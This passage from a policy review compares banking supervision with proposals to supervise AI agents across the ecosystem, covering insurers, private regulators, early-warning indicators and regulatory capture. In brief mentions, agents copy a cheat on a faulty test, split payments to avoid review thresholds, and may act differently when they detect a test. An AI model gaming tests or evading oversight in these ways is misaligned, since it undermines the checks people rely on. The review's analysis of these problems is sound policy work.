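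Paech proposes that countries cooperate where their interests align, accept differences elsewhere, and set conditions on market access so that each keeps some power over foreign firms. This approach favours a narrow mandate, because governments that will never agree about free expression may still agree that one faulty update should not stop payments in all their countries.

### What works without capital

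Proponents reply that they are copying the structure of bank supervision and do not need every part of it. Mehta proposes transferring the function of each banking tool, not its form. Exposure reports, stress tests and trading halts work without capital. Nagaraj and Lee's own comparison of banking with agents supports much of this reply. Nagaraj and Lee think a register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reach and how reversible their actions are, carries over well. They consider reverse stress testing even more useful for agents than for banks. In this test, the examiner starts from a disaster and works backwards to what could have caused it, which helps when nobody can list the possible attacks in advance.

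Much of a bank supervisor's daily work has little to do with capital. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI laboratories by contract, describes powers ranging from sending a letter to withdrawing a licence, with supervisors using the milder ones a thousand times for every use of the most severe. It also offers a precedent for starting without a law. When America had no central bank, New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house, which inspected members in response to rumours, published the results, and barred banks that did not pass, either temporarily or permanently. But such powers are useful only if supervisors exercise them. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years before the bank collapsed in 2023.

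Halts are the most doubtful part of the reply. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, no monitoring system or circuit breaker changes the probability of an irreversible catastrophe, because the damage is complete before anyone can react. But this result concerns only whether the catastrophe happens. Many irreversible harms accumulate, and a halt can limit the total. If a leak spreads from one hospital's agent to the next, a halt after the third hospital protects all the others.

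### Existing sector regulators

The least disruptive alternative is to leave agents to the regulators who already oversee the industries that use them. Many existing rules apply to an activity regardless of who or what performs it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites American rules on disputed transfers and suspicious transactions, and European rules on payments. These bind a firm in the same way whether an agent, a simple program or an employee made the decision.

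Sector regulators also know what harm a failure can do in their own industry. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the failure of an AI model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failure at a water utility might leave the pipes dry. One set of rules for both would probably be too strict for the bank or too lax for the utility.

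The main weakness is that a sector regulator can give orders only to the firms it regulates, which may know little about the risks in their own agents. Commercial secrecy is one reason, but Reed and colleagues add that the developer may not know about a flaw either, or that the flaw may appear only when one company's model interacts with another company's software. They also expect supervision after the event to become ineffective. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, but also regulate its suppliers according to what each one knows and controls.

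Rules about use can also fail to cover the developer, even when it is best placed to prevent harm. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each case, while the developer might have no duty to act, even though it could have made all the frauds harder to commit.

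Even if every regulator could reach the developers, each would still see only its own sector. Pendleton and colleagues note that electricity grids increasingly depend on AI, while AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A fault could spread from the grid to AI and back without any one regulator seeing all of it.

### Courts and insurers

Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, wants even less new regulation. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson opposes new statutes and agencies for AI and would rely on general law instead. Tort law lets people sue for harm, contract law enforces promises, and criminal law punishes fraud whether or not the fraudster used an agent. Judges adapt these principles case by case, using the facts of real disputes, whereas a legislature has to guess how the technology will develop. Dickinson also expects specialised rules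 to become outdated and end up serving large companies.

This approach suits an agent that harms one customer, but it works less well for a failure that hits thousands of companies at once. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and the vendor may not have enough money to compensate everyone. Ball, who sees an important role for tort law elsewhere in AI, notes that only about half of the money American courts award in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Most cases are dismissed or settled, so few set a precedent that other companies can follow. Ball also notes that Americans generally cannot sue their electricity company over a power cut. If courts treated model outages the same way, the vendor would pay nothing for the kind of failure that macroprudential supervision is meant to prevent.

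Insurance could act earlier, since an insurer can set a price and demand safeguards before anything goes wrong. But it depends on companies not all having losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €1 million because of an agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay €10 million a year, and €20 million is enough in about 998 years out of 1,000. If all the companies depend on one model and fail together, the expected payment is still €10 million a year, but it comes as a €1 billion bill about once a century. If investors want 8% a year for keeping the €20 million or €1 billion available, the insurer has to charge each company about €11,600 a year in the first case and €90,000 in the second.

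Insurers call this accumulation risk. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), it is currently low or manageable through policy exclusions, but it will probably grow quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why models are harder to insure than hurricanes. A hurricane comes from outside the economy, and insurers can estimate its damage from its wind speed, but they have no comparable measure for a fault in a shared model.

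Insurance therefore provides the least cover for the risks that proponents of a supervisor consider most dangerous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that exclusions and limits on each claim leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes that private insurers cover ordinary mistakes and a public or pooled fund cover shocks such as a bad model update. Such a fund would have a strong interest in knowing how many of its members relied on the same model, so it would have to do part of a supervisor's work.

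### Private regulators

Ball objects less to regulation than to giving one government agency a monopoly on it. AI companies could capture the agency, and teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professions whose work AI threatens could also lobby it, for example to require that a licensed human check everything an AI produces. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. Agencies also tend to adopt new technology late, and Congress may not fund them. Ball cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which lacked the money to enforce American export controls on AI chips properly despite support from both parties.

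Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. AI developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm caused by customers who misuse its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection.

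*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed the design that inspired Ball's. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would cover. In their version, companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator but can choose which one and can switch. The government sets the results that regulators must achieve and leaves the methods to them.

The main weakness, as all of these writers admit, is that private regulators may not be independent. Ball expects private bodies to recruit from the industry they oversee, and suggests making staff sell their shares and limiting how many can come from AI companies. Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulators might help their customers cheat, and that governments would still need money and technical staff to watch the regulators. In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they noted that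 two or three AI companies would be too few to support competing regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that AI companies might buy any start-ups that entered the market. The number of AI companies matters because a market with only a few model vendors also has the largest common exposure.

These proposals also do little about shared failures. Ball's legal protection covers misuse by customers, but a bad update harms customers who did nothing wrong. Each competing regulator would see only the incidents at the companies it oversees, and might miss a flaw that had appeared once at each of four companies. Mehta suggests combining the two designs, with private regulators doing the inspections and a public coordinator collecting their reports.

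### Resilience

Another group of critics would put more effort into coping with failures. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society cannot rely only on aligning models (getting them to pursue the goals people intend) or on keeping them out of the wrong hands. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case, defining resilience as society's ability to carry out a three-step cycle of adapting to AI. For a hospital that uses agents, resilience could mean having staff who can still book patients by hand, which would help whatever the fault was, even if nobody had foreseen it.

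Critics disagree about how much time there is to build resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where safety matters. One reason is that tests do not predict performance in use. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues argued instead that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure faster than anyone can make it safe. They also expect it to replace workers, leaving fewer people able to step in. If they are right, hospitals are losing their manual backup just as they need it more. They want safeguards now, before changes become too expensive.

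"Resilience" is also a vague term. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether such spending makes society more resilient. Resilience also has the same externality as prevention. A hospital that pays for backup staff bears the whole cost, but part of the benefit goes to neighbouring hospitals that would otherwise have to take its patients. Hospitals will therefore have too few backup staff unless someone requires or pays for them.

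### Limits on shared dependence

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single foundation model before something goes wrong, instead of only watching for trouble. For example, a regulator could cap the share of payment agents that run on one model, or require hospitals to keep a backup vendor.

A cap could help a lot. Suppose 1,000 agents use one model that fails on 1% of days, and assume again that harm grows with the square of the number of failures. Dividing the agents equally among four models with independent faults cuts expected harm by about three-quarters. Going from four models to eight removes only another eighth of the original harm. Small failures do become more frequent, since with four models at least one fails about one day in 25 instead of one in 100. A cap also makes attacks less rewarding, because it limits how many agents an attacker can reach through one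 flaw, while finding that flaw need not be any easier.

These figures depend on the models failing independently, and models from different vendors may share training data or a cloud provider. Agents on different models may also copy each other under stress, in which case Nagaraj and Lee would also vary the settings in which agents interact. A cap could push owners towards worse models. In Vaid's experiments, one model reported the faulty test every time while most agents copied the cheat, and a cap might have forced some owners to give that model up. Enforcing a cap would also require somebody to know which agents run on which model.

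### Who rejects a system-wide body

Only Dickinson comes close to rejecting every new public body, and even he allows for rare, modest and general changes to the law. Ball rejects a central government regulator but wants a government commission to license private regulators, and writes that governing the leading AI firms will probably require a "macroprudential" approach. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the targets. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and prioritise resilience over other defences, which does not rule out a supervisor. Mehta, Paech, and Nagaraj and Lee object only to parts of the banking template, and all want system-wide measures.

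Several of the alternatives would require the same information that a supervisor would need. An insurer cannot price accumulation risk, and a regulator cannot enforce a cap, without knowing who depends on which model. Dickinson's courts could work without this information, because they act after a harm has happened. The case for a register of shared dependencies is therefore stronger than the case for having any particular body use it.

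## Whether supervisors can see crises coming

An ecosystem-level supervisor would have to notice that agents were becoming dangerously dependent on something and act in time. Critics doubt that it could notice, because financial supervisors have so often missed the crises they were meant to prevent. The record is poor, but it includes cases where supervisors saw the danger and did too little. Better indicators can help only in cases where supervisors fail to see the danger.

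### The IMF before 2008

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and warns its member countries about risks. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of the IMF's management, reviewed the warnings the IMF gave from 2004 to 2007. The office checked only whether the IMF had identified the growing risks and told its members about them, and did not expect it to have predicted the date or size of the crisis. It found few clear warnings.

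The IMF's main message in those years was that large banks were sound, and it largely endorsed the financial practices of the United States and Britain. After the Asian crisis of the 1990s, it had set up a regular exercise to find vulnerable countries, but it left out the advanced economies even though members of its own board asked to include them. The exercise therefore could not have identified the United States, where the global financial crisis began.

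Some IMF staff saw parts of the problem. The IMF's financial stability report mentioned several risks that later materialised, but only in general terms, with no estimate of their scale and alongside a reassuring outlook. Its main economic report left them out. The IMF also warned urgently that large trade imbalances could cause the dollar to collapse, but did not connect those imbalances with the risks building up in the financial system. The evaluators blamed groupthink, departments that worked in isolation, and a culture that discouraged dissent.

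A supervisor of agents could fail in the same way even with good information. One of its teams might report that most hospitals now book patients through the same model, and another that the model's vendor tests its updates badly. Neither report looks alarming unless someone puts the two together.

Central banks did no better than the IMF. *Policy in Adaptive Financial Markets* (Oet, Ong and Gramlich, 2013) points out that the crisis surprised both the Federal Reserve, which regulated banks intensively, and the Bank of England, which regulated them much more lightly. But it also cites many economists who thought the rules of the time were largely microprudential. The IMF could watch the whole system but had no authority over banks, while the supervisors who had that authority mostly watched one bank at a time. The crisis is therefore better evidence that nobody was doing macroprudential supervision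 than that such supervision doesn't work.

### A stress test that two failing companies passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. In 1992 Congress created an agency to supervise them and told it to base their capital requirements on a stress test. The agency spent almost a decade designing the test, and prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had effectively no risk of insolvency. Both companies held more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

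Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They found that the agency had estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lenders had since changed how they chose borrowers. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted.

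The agency may have left the model unchanged partly because it was so transparent. The law required the agency to disclose the test in full, and it published every equation and estimate in the government's official journal, so any significant change would have taken a lot of administrative work. Proposals for supervising AI agents differ on how much to disclose. Tomašev and colleagues would keep alarm thresholds secret and change them often, while Mehta would publish the tables for scoring risk. Published rules let outsiders check the supervisor's work, but they can become too much trouble to update.

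The agency's scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would fall by 11%, but they fell by 18%. It also assumed that prices would rise for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default. The test covered only the mortgages that the companies already had, but the loans that contributed most to their failure dated from 2007 and 2008. A stress test for agents would have the same flaw if it covered only the agents in use on the day of the test.

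Frame and colleagues then calculated what a better test would have shown. If the agency had updated the model every quarter and included facts such as borrowers' credit scores, it would have found a shortage of capital a year earlier than it did. If it had also used the actual fall in house prices as its scenario, it would have found the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue. The first calculation is the fairer test of the supervisors, since nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. In the agency's defense, Frame and colleagues add that a scenario that turns out too mild doesn't prove the test was badly designed, because requiring enough capital to survive anything might cost more than it saves.

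### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, and in March 2023 the depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised the bank, published a review of its own work the following month. It blamed the bank's board and managers first, but also concluded that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they did find.

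The Federal Reserve had not yet stress-tested SVB, which had grown so fast that its first test was not due until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because the severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with short-term interest rates near zero, whereas rising rates hurt SVB. According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, the review also blamed a 2019 change that exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a shift towards less assertive supervision.

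SVB is the clearest case of supervisors who saw a problem and did too little about it. A better indicator would have added another problem to those they were already slow to act on. Similarly, a supervisor of agents might know that 70% of hospital booking agents run on one model and still be unwilling to make hospitals pay for a second model.

The supervisors of SVB, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were microprudential, but these supervisors' failures still weaken the case for an ecosystem-level supervisor, because it would use many of the same tools and a whole ecosystem is harder to watch than two mortgage companies.

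### How to score an early-warning indicator

Inquiries like these cannot show how often supervisors are right, because they are held only after crises. Early-warning indicators are easier to judge. Credit growth, for example, can be measured every quarter, so researchers can compare its values before crises with its values in quiet times.

Researchers choose a threshold for an indicator and count an alarm whenever the indicator goes above it. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but also causes more false alarms, meaning alarms that no crisis follows. To compare indicators without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This score is the chance that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen period before a crisis than in a randomly chosen quiet period. An indicator no better than a coin toss scores 0.5, and a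 perfect one scores 1.

Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, scored four indicators on data from 27 economies since about 1980, covering 25 banking crises. The credit gap scored highest, at 0.93. It measures how far private debt, as a share of national income, has risen above its long-run trend. The share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments scored 0.91, property prices 0.80 and economic growth 0.75. For comparison, a widely used blood test for prostate cancer scores about 0.80.

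These scores overstate how well the indicators predict crises, because they count an alarm as correct if a crisis begins any time in the next five years. When Drehmann and Juselius looked at each quarter before a crisis separately, the credit gap scored between 0.75 and 0.84, and economic growth did little better than chance.

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms when crises are rare. In this sample, a country has a crisis about once every 20 to 25 years, so crises begin in roughly 4% of years. Suppose an indicator catches 80% of crises and gives a false alarm in 20% of quiet years. In 1,000 years of data (25 countries for 40 years, for example), there are 40 crises, and the indicator catches 32 of them. It also gives 192 false alarms in the 960 quiet years. Only 32 of its 224 alarms, or about 14%, are followed by a crisis:

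P(crisis | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.96) ≈ 0.14.

The alarms are still useful, because an alarm raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 4% to 14%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1%. But for half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 3%.

Whether a 14% chance justifies action depends on what the action costs. In Drehmann and Juselius's model, a policymaker decides whether to make banks build up a buffer. Let R be the cost of the buffer, C the cost of a crisis, and γ the share of that cost which the buffer would prevent. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if

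P(crisis | alarm) × γC > R.

If one alarm in seven is correct, the buffer is worthwhile only if the losses it prevents in a crisis are more than seven times its cost. Without an indicator, the policymaker would have to keep the buffer in place every year, and those losses would have to be more than 25 times its annual cost.

Suppose hospitals could keep a backup model ready for a year at a total cost of €100 million, and that this would prevent €1 billion of damage if the main model failed badly. If bad failures were as rare and as hard to predict as banking crises, paying for the backup after each alarm would prevent €143 million of damage on average, more than the backup costs. Paying for it every year would prevent an average of only €40 million a year. An indicator whose alarms are false six times out of seven would therefore still be worth having. But policymakers rarely know these costs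 and benefits, as Drehmann and Juselius acknowledge.

Alarms are also right more often if they only have to predict a crisis at some point in the next few years. If a country has a crisis every 25 years, one year in five falls within the five years before a crisis. If an indicator gave an alarm in 80% of those years and 20% of the others, half of its alarms would be right. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) found in historical data that when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly, a crisis began within three years about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% in normal times. Crises are therefore partly predictable over a period of a few years.

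### Nine models compared

Combining several indicators should give better warnings than using one. Alessi, Antunes and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing different early warning systems*, compared nine models, built mostly by researchers at European central banks. All used the same list of European banking crises and had to give an alarm one to five years before a crisis.

| Type of model | AUROC | Pre-crisis periods missed | False alarms in quiet periods |
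|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with separate effects for each country | 0.99 | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Regression that includes each country's crisis history | 0.97 | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Regression with global economic conditions | 0.93 | 7.3% | 22.0% |
| Decision tree using variables chosen by machine learning | 0.93 | 48.0% | 3.0% |
| Single indicator based on credit growth | 0.89 | 88.8% | 1.7% |
| Regression with conditions in partner countries | 0.89 | 6.2% | 31.1% |
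| Average of many regressions | 0.86 | 7.9% | 59.9% |
| Simple decision tree | 0.84 | 0.0% | 42.5% |
| Regression with banks' balance sheets | 0.72 | 50.0% | 23.0% |

Two of the models have AUROCs of about 0.89, but one missed 89% of the pre-crisis periods and the other only 6%. Much of that difference comes from where the researchers set the threshold. A supervisor would also have to set a threshold, and would get the blame for either missed crises or false alarms.

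The best results in the table probably overstate how well the models predict crises, because they measure how well each model fits the crises used to build it. A fairer test is to build a model without some of the crises and see whether it predicts them. But about 40% of the crises in the data happened between 2008 and 2012, so leaving those out removes much of the evidence. The few such tests gave mixed results. The model with global conditions gave an alarm several years before the Scandinavian crises of around 1990, while the model with banks' balance sheets missed Sweden's crisis in 1991. Alessi and colleagues warn that the top model's very close fit might be a problem in forecasting new crises, and they recommend that policymakers use several models together.

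The comparison also showed that a supervisor may not be able to use its most accurate model. Two of the researchers found that a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, predicted crises extremely well. But they thought a supervisor would find it hard to defend using its predictions to impose requirements on banks, because nobody could see how it had reached them. They used it only to choose the variables for a simpler tree that people could follow. A supervisor that wanted to restrict an AI model vendor would also have to give reasons that the vendor could challenge.

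### Why crises are hard to foresee

Danielsson and Uthemann think the difficulty has a more fundamental cause than poor models. They asked whether regulators could use AI to prevent financial crises, but much of their argument applies to human supervisors too.

They start with the shortage of data. A typical rich country is in a systemic crisis only one year in 43, whereas a supervisor looking for fraud has thousands of cases to learn from. If crises began that rarely, the share of alarms that are correct in the earlier example would fall from 14% to 9%.

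The few crises on record have the same underlying causes, such as heavy borrowing, complexity that hides who owes what, and a rush for safety when trouble starts. But supervisors have to write rules about particular products and institutions, and those differ each time. A supervisor that tried to monitor every possible danger would get a huge number of alerts, most of them false, and might discourage useful risk-taking.

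Banks also change their behaviour in response to the rules. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Suppose crises have usually followed when banks' mortgage lending grew by more than 10% a year, and a supervisor starts to restrict any bank that exceeds this rate. Banks will increase their lending by 9.9%, or fund mortgages through companies that the supervisor doesn't watch, so the indicator will look safe while the risk continues to grow.

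Finally, nobody can say exactly what the supervisor should be preventing, because "financial stability" is too vague to calculate with. In a severe crisis, political leaders take charge and decide what to save and who should pay, sometimes changing or suspending the law to do it. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that an AI system could not have clear objectives for such a situation in advance.

The argument that each crisis is unique is compatible with the credit gap's high scores across 25 crises. Debt tends to build up before most crises, so an indicator can show that the system has become fragile even if it cannot show which part will fail first.

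The record is also biased against supervisors. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that crises are surprising almost by definition, because the authorities would have prevented any that they saw coming. If so, a list of crises leaves out the supervisors' successes. Drehmann and Juselius similarly argue that if an indicator's warning leads banks to build up enough capital to avoid a crisis, the warning will look false afterwards. The poor record is therefore weaker evidence against supervisors, but they cannot take credit for preventing crises that might never have happened anyway.

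### Whether the argument applies to agents

Some of these problems are smaller for agents. Vaid could run a network of 256 agents repeatedly and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with the banking system. Small failures are also common enough to study. But there is still hardly any record of a failure across a whole population of agents with different owners, which is what a supervisor most needs to predict. The data would also go out of date quickly. The mortgage model was badly wrong within about ten years of the last loans it was based on, and a model of how agents behave might be wrong after the next release.

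The most obvious danger, a fault in a shared model, is easier to anticipate than a financial crisis. A supervisor can know that an update will eventually be faulty, and find out who would be affected, without predicting which update it will be. The objective is also clearer, at least for this kind of failure, because a supervisor can check outcomes such as whether hospitals can still book patients. Attacks are harder to plan for, since attackers look for methods nobody has seen before.

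Adaptation is probably a bigger problem with agents than with banks. In a 2025 article for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI is very good at finding gaps in financial rules, such as a way to get the same economic result with a lower capital requirement. An agent's owner may not intend this. If a supervisor reviews every payment above €10,000 and an agent is told to pay suppliers as quickly as possible, the agent may learn to split a €30,000 bill into four parts.

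The largest difference between supervising banks and supervising AI agents is speed. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten financial crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, because AI systems can react to each other immediately. Drehmann and Juselius say a warning about banks has to come at least a year ahead, because banks need about that long to raise more capital. If a supervisor could slow agents down automatically, a few minutes' warning might be enough, and detecting a failure early would matter more than forecasting it.

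But constant monitoring makes the problem of false alarms worse. Suppose a monitor checks an agent ecosystem every hour and there is one serious incident a year. Even if the monitor catches 99% of incidents and gives a false alarm in only 1% of quiet hours, it will give about 88 false alarms a year. If each alarm triggers a five-minute slowdown of all agents, and each slowdown costs €50,000, the slowdowns are worthwhile only if stopping the incident saves more than about €4.5 million. Shutting everything down for a day after each alarm would almost certainly cost too much.

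Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that supervisors could depend less on past data by connecting their own AI to the AI systems of financial firms and testing how those systems would respond to a shock. The Bank of England ran a similar exercise with people in 2024, letting firms change their strategies as a simulated crisis developed. Testing agents this way could reveal a new danger that indicators based on past failures would not include. But agents might behave differently in a test than in a real emergency, especially if they could tell they were being tested.

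### Preparing without a forecast

Supporters of macroprudential supervision reply that its main purpose is to help the system survive crises, which doesn't require predicting them. The Federal Reserve made this argument about Silicon Valley Bank, concluding that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

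Agur and Sharma, two economists writing about financial regulation, also recommend strong permanent rules, with adjustable measures added when conditions call for them. They doubt that adjustable measures can work alone. A central bank that raises interest rates can point to a published inflation figure, but there is no such figure for systemic risk, so opponents of a new restriction can dispute the measurement behind it.

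Permanent protections would suit agents for the same reason. In the earlier example, dividing agents among four models with independent faults reduces the expected harm by about three-quarters, whichever model fails and whenever it does. But they cost money every year, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how often serious failures happen. Estimating that frequency is much easier than predicting the next failure, but no one has done it yet for agents.

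Some evidence suggests that macroprudential tools work. The MIT economist Kristin Forbes, in *Macroprudential Policy* (2019), reviewed the research from the decade after the 2008 crisis and found that many of the tools affect what they directly target. When regulators make banks hold larger reserves, total credit grows more slowly. Limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the borrower's income or the home's value slow the growth of household debt. Limits on banks' foreign-currency business reduce their borrowing and lending in foreign currencies.

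The evidence that these tools make the whole economy safer is weaker. Forbes called it mixed but found signs of benefits. In some studies, for example, particular rules helped keep credit flowing during downturns. One study of foreign-currency rules found that they made banks less sensitive to exchange rates but did little for the rest of the economy. Most of the tools had come into wide use only during a long recovery, so few had been tested in a serious crisis.

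The results are weaker partly because risk moves to places the rules don't cover. When British regulators raised capital requirements for domestic banks, foreign banks increased their lending in Britain, replacing about a third of what the domestic banks had cut. When regulators limited banks' foreign-currency borrowing, companies issued more foreign-currency debt themselves, offsetting about a tenth of the reduction. These shifts were smaller than the direct effects, so total risk probably fell. But Forbes warns that the risk that moves may become more dangerous, because it ends up with people who understand it less and whom supervisors don't watch.

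The start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 tested macroprudential supervision. Agur and Sharma write that banks may have done better than in 2008, but that governments and central banks again had to rescue the parts of finance outside the banks. A rule for agents could have a similar result. If a supervisor capped the share of payment agents on one model, some owners might switch to a cheap copy of the same model under another name. The register would then show more variety than existed, and the copy would probably have the same faults.

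Supervisors have also been slow to use the tools they have. The countercyclical buffer has wide support among economists and fairly clear instructions, yet only about six countries had raised it by 2017, according to Forbes. Raising it is politically unattractive because the drawbacks are immediate and the benefits may take years to appear. Agur and Sharma add that central banks may put off raising it because they know they can lend in an emergency later. A supervisor of agents would have no similar way to step in later, so delay would do more harm.

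One remedy is to decide on the response before the alarm. Mehta's proposal does this only in part, because the coordinator could still do nothing when the index of AI capabilities rose. An automatic response would remove that discretion, but every false alarm would also trigger it. If only one alarm in seven is right, six of every seven responses will be unnecessary, so the response has to be one the ecosystem can tolerate that often, such as a short slowdown or a temporary ban on connecting new agents to the most widely used model.

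## Whether the supervisor would be captured

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts from serving the public interest to serving the regulated industry's. A captured supervisor can see a danger in time and still do nothing, because the companies it oversees have talked it out of acting. Critics think an ecosystem-level supervisor would be especially vulnerable to capture. It would oversee a handful of model vendors that have far more money than it does, understand the technology better, and can offer its staff higher salaries.

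### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the classic argument about capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can do things that companies cannot do for themselves, such as subsidise them, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices. In return, an industry can offer politicians the votes and money they need. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson cites this line in arguing against new laws for AI.

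The industry tends to win because its gains are concentrated and the public's losses are spread thinly. Suppose a rule earns three model vendors €300 million a year and costs 60 million people €6 each. The public loses €360 million, more than the vendors gain. But each vendor would spend millions to keep the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to oppose it for the sake of €6.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser in states where many farmers owned trucks, and tighter where railways carried freight over short distances and so had the most to lose to trucks. The farmers' success suggests that the best-organised group wins, whether or not it is the regulated industry.

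A rule that pleases an industry may also be a good rule, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a demanding test for claims of capture. Anyone who alleges it has to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, in which the industry shifts the rules in its favour but the public still benefits from having them. Only strong capture is a reason not to create a supervisor, though the risk of weak capture is a reason to design one carefully.

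### How banks influence their supervisors

Lobbying is the most visible route to capture. Thomas Lambert, in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019), found that supervisors were 44.7% less likely to begin an enforcement action against American banks that lobbied than against those that did not. The lobbying banks were also riskier and performed worse, so better management is unlikely to explain the gap. Lambert also tried to isolate the effect of lobbying with instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that makes a bank more likely to lobby but has no other connection with enforcement. Researchers can rarely be sure they have found such a factor.

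Critics most often cite jobs in the industry as the route to capture, and the evidence on this route is more favorable to supervisors. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank has a reason not to offend it. If examiners traded leniency for jobs, they should leave for banks mostly when enforcement is lax. In *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators from their published CVs and found that more of them left when enforcement was intense. They argue that strict enforcement makes people who know the rules more valuable to banks. This gives regulators little reason to go easy on banks, though it may give them a reason to like complicated rules.

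The same CVs also show that more regulators left for private jobs during booms, and that the best-educated stayed for shorter and shorter periods. A supervisor of agents could likewise lose its best engineers just when companies were connecting new agents fastest, even if none of those engineers had shown favouritism to anyone.

Supervisors also depend on the industry for information, including the internal risk models that help set large banks' capital requirements. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that when German banks began using such models for this purpose, the banks' estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than reported. An AI model vendor would have at least as much room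 to choose favourable figures, since it decides which tests to run on its own model and which results to keep.

The last route to capture is a shared outlook, which requires no money to change hands. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators adopting the views of people they identify with, look up to or know personally. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report, which the bank kept confidential until the official crisis inquiry released it, described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. Managers watered down findings until everyone could agree on them. One employee recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. The report relies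 on interviews at one institution, but it fits the Federal Reserve's later account of Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors found problems but did not press the bank hard enough to fix them.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides the cleanest comparison of strict and lenient supervisors. Under American law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks at fixed intervals, so differences between the banks cannot explain differences between their ratings. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. In states where supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid.

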